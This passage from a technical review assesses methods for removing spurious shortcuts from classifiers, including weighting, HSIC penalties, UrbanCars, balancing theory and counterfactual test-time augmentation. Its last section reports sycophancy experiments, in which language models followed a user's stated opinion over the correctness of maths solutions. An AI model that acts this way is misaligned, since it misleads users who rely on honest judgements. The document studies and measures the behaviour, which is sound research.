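In nine of its ten runs, the raw-image variant corrected for only one of the two shortcuts, so it is the paper's closest test of removing one and leaving the other. It was less robust than the full method, even with the HSIC penalty. The drop in robustness might be greater with unrelated shortcuts. Here the background and the patches were 70% correlated with each other, so correcting for one also removed part of the other's correlation with the bird.

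It is harder to tell how much the HSIC penalty contributed. Each model with this penalty was the best of up to 16 combinations of α and γ, while each model without it had two possible settings, an L2 penalty of either 0 or 0.0001. All the models trained for 500 passes through the data. With such a weak L2 penalty or none, the models without HSIC may have memorised their training images, leaving the weights with little effect. Zheng and Makar did not try weights with a strong L2 penalty like the one that had helped Sagawa and colleagues, so some of the advantage they attribute to HSIC may come from having any strong penalty.

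Overfitting could also explain why standard training did not perform best on its own training distribution. Zheng and Makar's explanation is instead that the HSIC penalty makes better use of limited data. They also note that weighting is equivalent to Sagawa and colleagues' method in some special cases, but they did not run that method directly.

### One shortcut in eye photographs

The second experiment tested a target label with more than two values. Zheng and Makar used retinal photographs from EyePACS, a screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, and trained models to predict the five grades of the disease. The only auxiliary label marked black patches that they had added to the images themselves. In training, 90% of the images without retinopathy had patches, compared with 10% of the images with it. The flipped distribution reversed these figures. The results are averages over 10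 runs:

| Model | Flipped | Ideal | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.69 (0.009) | 0.82 (0.003) | 0.92 (0.001) |
| Weights only | 0.68 (0.015) | 0.82 (0.005) | 0.92 (0.001) |
| Full method | 0.72 (0.026) | 0.83 (0.007) | 0.91 (0.007) |

Zheng and Makar write that their method "vastly outperforms" the others under the most severe shift. The gap between it and standard training is 0.03. The numbers in brackets are labeled standard errors in the table header and the text, but standard deviations in the caption. If they are standard errors, the gap is about 1.1 times its own standard error, and chance alone would produce one at least as large more than a quarter of the time. If they are standard deviations, the gap is about 3.4 standard errors and probably real, though still small.

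A risk-invariant predictor would have the same AUROC on all three distributions. The full method's AUROC fell by 0.19 when the correlation was reversed, from 0.91 to 0.72, compared with a drop of 0.23 for standard training. The final models therefore still relied heavily on the patches, even though the selection procedure was meant to reject such models. On the ideal distribution, the method gained 0.01 over standard training, whereas the older method had gained 0.13 on chest X-rays (0.75 against 0.62), also with 90% agreement in training.

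The weights had no benefit on their own, which is also surprising. In theory they are enough to remove a shortcut when data are plentiful, and this dataset was larger than Waterbirds. Zheng and Makar do not discuss the result. One possible cause is the classifier used to compute the weights, which the paper does not specify. If it had no interaction term, all the weights would be about equal, and "weights only" would be almost the same as standard training.

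Another possible cause is that the Zheng and Makar pseudocode uses the classifier's output, instead of the odds, as the weight. If that output is a probability, the weights in the 90% example are 0.357 and 0.833 instead of 0.56 and 5, and agreement falls to only 79% instead of 50%. This may be shorthand, since the main text gives the correct formula. Either error would also weaken the HSIC penalty, which uses the same weights. The experiment code is public, so someone could check.

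### Untested cases and stated limits

The main advantage of the new training step is that it accepts any number and type of labels, but the experiments barely test this flexibility. Every auxiliary label was binary, with no continuous labels such as age, and no experiment included more than two shortcuts at once. The bird experiment had eight combinations of target label and shortcuts and the eye experiment had ten, few enough to calculate the weights by counting.

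The medical evidence is even more limited. Zheng and Makar did not test the selection step on clinical images, because the eye data had only one auxiliary label to choose from. They also did not test the method on clinical data with several shortcuts, or on any shortcut that occurs naturally. A method that handles small, sharply defined patches well could still fail to handle the subtler effects of a patient's sex or an old funduscope.

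Zheng and Makar name overlap as the main limitation. If many labels are relevant, some combinations may be missing even after the selection step, especially in small samples, and permutation weighting cannot make up for the missing combinations. Zheng and Makar advise checking overlap first, and note that no method that learns from data can generalise to a missing subgroup without strong assumptions or additional data.

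Zheng and Makar also urge caution about using the method for fairness. The trained model may still encode some biases, and the selection step may be inappropriate because practitioners may want to choose the sensitive attribute themselves. For example, a hospital that wants to treat men and women equally should not stop correcting for sex just because a statistical test failed to detect it in the images.

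## Related work on several shortcuts and on language models, June 2022 to November 2026

Zheng and Makar argued for correcting all relevant shortcuts together, but had only indirect evidence of what happens when a method corrects one and misses another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested this directly in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (December 2022).

They built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting a car and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, onto a background photograph, such as an alley or a forest road. The model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the images and neither does in 0.25%. The table shows accuracy on data with the training proportions, and the change in percentage points when the background,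 the object or both match the wrong type of car.

| Training method | Shortcut labels used | Accuracy | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Worst-group | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Worst-group | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Worst-group | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
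| Subsampling | Object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

With background labels alone, worst-group training, which Sagawa and colleagues had used on Waterbirds, made the background much less of a problem but more than doubled the loss from a misleading object. All four label-based methods in the study amplified whichever shortcut had no label, but none amplified either shortcut when both were labeled.

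This supports the case for joint removal, although Li and colleagues did not test Zheng and Makar's method. It also shows that joint removal needs a lot of data. Subsampling until all groups are the same size leaves about 1% of the images here, and accuracy fell to 71.1%. Weighting keeps every image, but at these correlations 10,000 weighted images give averages only about as precise as 120 unweighted ones, compared with 1,900 when only one shortcut needs correcting.

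Some methods try to infer the shortcut from the mistakes of a partly trained network instead of using shortcut labels. On UrbanCars, the network relied mainly on the background after one pass through the data and more on the object after two. The results of one such method, EIIL, therefore depended on which network it used. With the network from one pass, it cut the background loss to 4.2 points but raised the object loss to 24.7. With the network from two passes, the background loss was 21.5 and the object loss was 6.8. Zheng and Makar avoid this dependence on timing by testing recorded labels.

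Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had recorded, the kind that Zheng and Makar's tests cannot detect. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every test image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers, each on images with one shortcut altered, and combines their predictions. Its accuracy on UrbanCars was 96.7%, which fell by 2.1 points with a misleading background, 2.7 with a misleading object and 5.9 with both. It needs no shortcut labels, but someone has to know what the shortcuts are and how to alter them in an image.

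### Why correcting one shortcut can make errors worse

*MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for handling several shortcuts in transformer networks, still lists the interaction between shortcuts as an open problem. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explained this interaction for a simple linear model. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the score for the correct answer by an amount that depends on how well the feature predicts the label. With enough data, that amount is log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) for a feature that agrees with the label a fraction ρ of the time.

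Suppose the car itself points to the right answer 90% of the time, for a contribution of 2.2, and each shortcut does so 95% of the time, for 2.9. The model is right when the total is positive. For images in which the car's own features point the right way, the totals are:

| Image | No correction | Background corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background misleading | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
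| Object misleading | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Both misleading | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

When only the object is misleading, the background cancels it out and the model answers correctly. Correcting for the background removes that help, but the worst total still improves, from −3.7 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as a method corrects more shortcuts. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since correcting either shortcut reduced the loss when both were misleading. Alavi also found the predicted pattern in deep networks.

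This means that if Zheng and Makar's selection step misses a label, the final model can be worse for some patients than an uncorrected one. Missing a weak shortcut may not matter, because the model gets every group right as long as the genuine features outweigh all the uncorrected shortcuts together. The theory assumes that the shortcuts are independent within each class, which was not true of the background and patches in Zheng and Makar's bird images.

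### When balancing and penalties interfere

Zheng and Makar balance the data with weights and then add an independence penalty. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024), Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, including Makar's earlier co-author D'Amour, studied how balancing interacts with such a penalty.

In the first test by Schrouff and colleagues, a network had to classify handwritten digits as small or large, with a band of coloured noise as the shortcut. Balancing the data raised accuracy from 0.717 to 0.880 on images where the correlation was absent. When they added a green cross as a second shortcut but still balanced only for the noise, accuracy on images without either correlation was 0.647. Adding an MMD penalty for the noise, calculated within each class, lowered accuracy in the worst group to the level of guessing. They suspect that the network relied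 entirely on the cross. A penalty can therefore do more harm than weights alone if a shortcut is missing from the selected labels.

Balancing can also fail when part of the image depends jointly on the target and the shortcut, as it would if retinopathy looked different in men and women. In a digit experiment with this kind of dependence, a model trained with balancing misclassified almost every image in the worst group. This time a moderate penalty helped considerably.

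Combining balancing with an independence penalty is riskier when the label is a result of the input, such as the "helpful" votes on a review. Before balancing, the useful part of the text is independent of the shortcut. Balancing makes the two dependent because it changes which texts appear with which shortcut, so the penalty then removes useful information. In an experiment with Amazon reviews, a medium-strength penalty made performance more stable under changes in the correlation when the training data were unbalanced, but less stable when they were balanced. Zheng and Makar's combination is sound under their anti-causal graph, but that graph is disputable even in the eye example if the recorded grade is a doctor's reading of the photograph.

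Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, had already proved a broader version of this warning, that no single fixed constraint is right in every case. In their main graph the relevant features cause the label, and the right constraint depends on how each attribute is related to the label. If a hidden common cause links the attribute and the label, the relevant features are independent of the attribute overall, but not necessarily within each class. If the label causes the attribute, this independence holds within each class but not overall.

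Users of their method, CACM, therefore specify what kind of relationship each attribute has with the label, and CACM applies the matching penalty. They tested it on digits whose colour was correlated with the label and whose rotation varied independently. CACM classified 54.1% of images from an unseen distribution correctly, compared with 25.2% for standard training and 24.1% for an ordinary MMD penalty. The improvement is large, but 54.1% is only slightly better than guessing between two classes. Zheng and Makar can use one penalty for all their relevant labels because they assume that all of them have the same kind of relationship with the target.

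Schrouff and colleagues also tested balancing on a correlation they had not created. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, about half of the women have blond hair but only 7% of the men do. Balancing raised a network's accuracy at detecting blond hair in the worst group from 0.314 to 0.674, while an MMD penalty without balancing lowered it to 0.146. The balanced model's overall accuracy was 0.839, and the researchers think the wide remaining gap may come from other attributes they had not corrected for.

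The effect of the penalty also depends on its strength. In the experiments of *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025), weak penalties left the shortcuts in place, while very strong ones removed the shortcuts but left the model unable to predict.

### Weights without recorded labels

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses permutation weighting, as Zheng and Makar did. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts that people can understand, such as "beach" or "webbed feet", and then predicts the label from those scores. In the paper's method, CBDebug, an expert marks the concepts the model should not use, and the model's scores for those concepts serve as the auxiliary labels.

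CBDebug needs no recorded attributes, and it relies on an expert instead of statistical tests to identify shortcuts. This gives the expert the control that Zheng and Makar thought a fairness application might need. But the method works only if the shortcut appears among the model's concepts and the expert recognises it.

The scores are continuous and there can be many of them, so CBDebug uses permutation weighting, which Zheng and Makar had described for this setting but not tested in it. Enouen and Galhotra average the weights over several shuffles. Weighting alone can make training unstable when a few images get very large weights, so they also alter images in which the shortcut agrees with the label, for instance by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. CBDebug has no HSIC penalty. It improved worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original model, but this gain reflects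 both the weighting and the altered images.

### Removing a shortcut from a finished language model

All these methods change how a model is trained, which most users of a large language model cannot do. In October 2026, Makar and three MIT researchers proposed a correction for models that are already trained. Their paper, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026), calls reliance on shortcuts "a major impediment to LLM safety and reliability". One of its examples is sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees.

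Their method, CTTA, rewrites a text once for each possible value of the shortcut, changing nothing else. For example, if the task is to tell from a biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal, and gender is the shortcut, one version describes a man and the other a woman. The language model classifies both versions, and CTTA averages its predictions. The result does not depend on the gender in the original text, as long as the weights in the average do not depend on it.

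The theory uses the same anti-causal graph as Makar's earlier work. For a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly, the prediction for a version with shortcut value s is

log-odds = (log-odds of the optimal risk-invariant predictor) + λ(s)

where λ(s) = log[P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)]. The shortcut shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every text. Suppose that 95% of the attorneys in training were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. Equal weights then give these probabilities that the person is a paralegal:

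| Optimal prediction | Version about a man | Version about a woman | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 0.92 |

With any fixed weights, the averages are in the same order as the optimal predictions, because a higher optimal prediction raises the result for both versions. AUROC depends only on this order, so the averages have the same AUROC as the optimal predictor. But the probabilities are wrong, since people whose biographies score 0.66 are paralegals 90% of the time.

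Correct probabilities require weights that vary with the text. The weight for each shortcut value should be its share among training texts with the same job-related content. For the biography in the middle row, this share is 0.86 for a woman and 0.14 for a man, and the weighted average is 0.90. Users do not know these shares, so Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the language model assigns to each version of the text. This works only if the model has learned the text distribution of the same training data and the editor makes all versions equally natural. Their final procedure, Select-CTTA, runs three checks on unlabelled test data and uses equal weights if any check fails.

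### The sycophancy and occupation tests

For the sycophancy test, six open-weight models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters judged whether solutions to maths problems were correct. Each solution ended with a user's opinion that it was correct or incorrect, or that the user was unsure. In the fine-tuning data, 95% of the incorrect solutions came with the opinion "incorrect", compared with 5% of the correct ones. The test data reversed these figures. The occupation test used the same design with gender, and Claude Opus rewrote the biographies. The table gives the mean AUROC over the six models:

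| Task | Fine-tuning | No correction | Select-CTTA | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | All tokens | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths | Answer only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Maths | None | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Occupation | All tokens | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation | Answer only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Occupation | None | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

The maths result without fine-tuning is the most relevant to ordinary use. Even without training on the reversed correlation, these models followed the user's opinion so closely that they usually ranked incorrect solutions above correct ones.

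The size of the gains depends partly on how severe the test is. When the opinion was unrelated to correctness, the uncorrected models scored 0.563 after fine-tuning on all tokens and 0.549 without fine-tuning, while the Select-CTTA scores stayed at 0.725 and 0.609. The correction also lowers scores when the shortcut is still reliable. On maths data with the same correlation as in training, the models fine-tuned on all tokens scored 0.961 without the correction.

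Select-CTTA beat balanced training on maths when both used all-token fine-tuning. Matton and colleagues suggest that its weights provide a second source of information about the label, since the model assigns a higher probability to a text when the opinion fits the solution. But balanced training on the answer alone reached 0.791, so someone with labelled data and access to the model would still do better to retrain it. Select-CTTA also left the models weak at grading, and they classified only 60% of solutions correctly after all-token fine-tuning.

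CTTA assumes one known shortcut with known values. In principle, that shortcut could combine several, but twelve binary shortcuts would require 4,096 versions of every text. Matton and colleagues name shortcut discovery as a useful extension. CTTA could not simply use Zheng and Makar's tests for this, because the tests require examples with both target and auxiliary labels, and CTTA is meant for users who have no labelled data.
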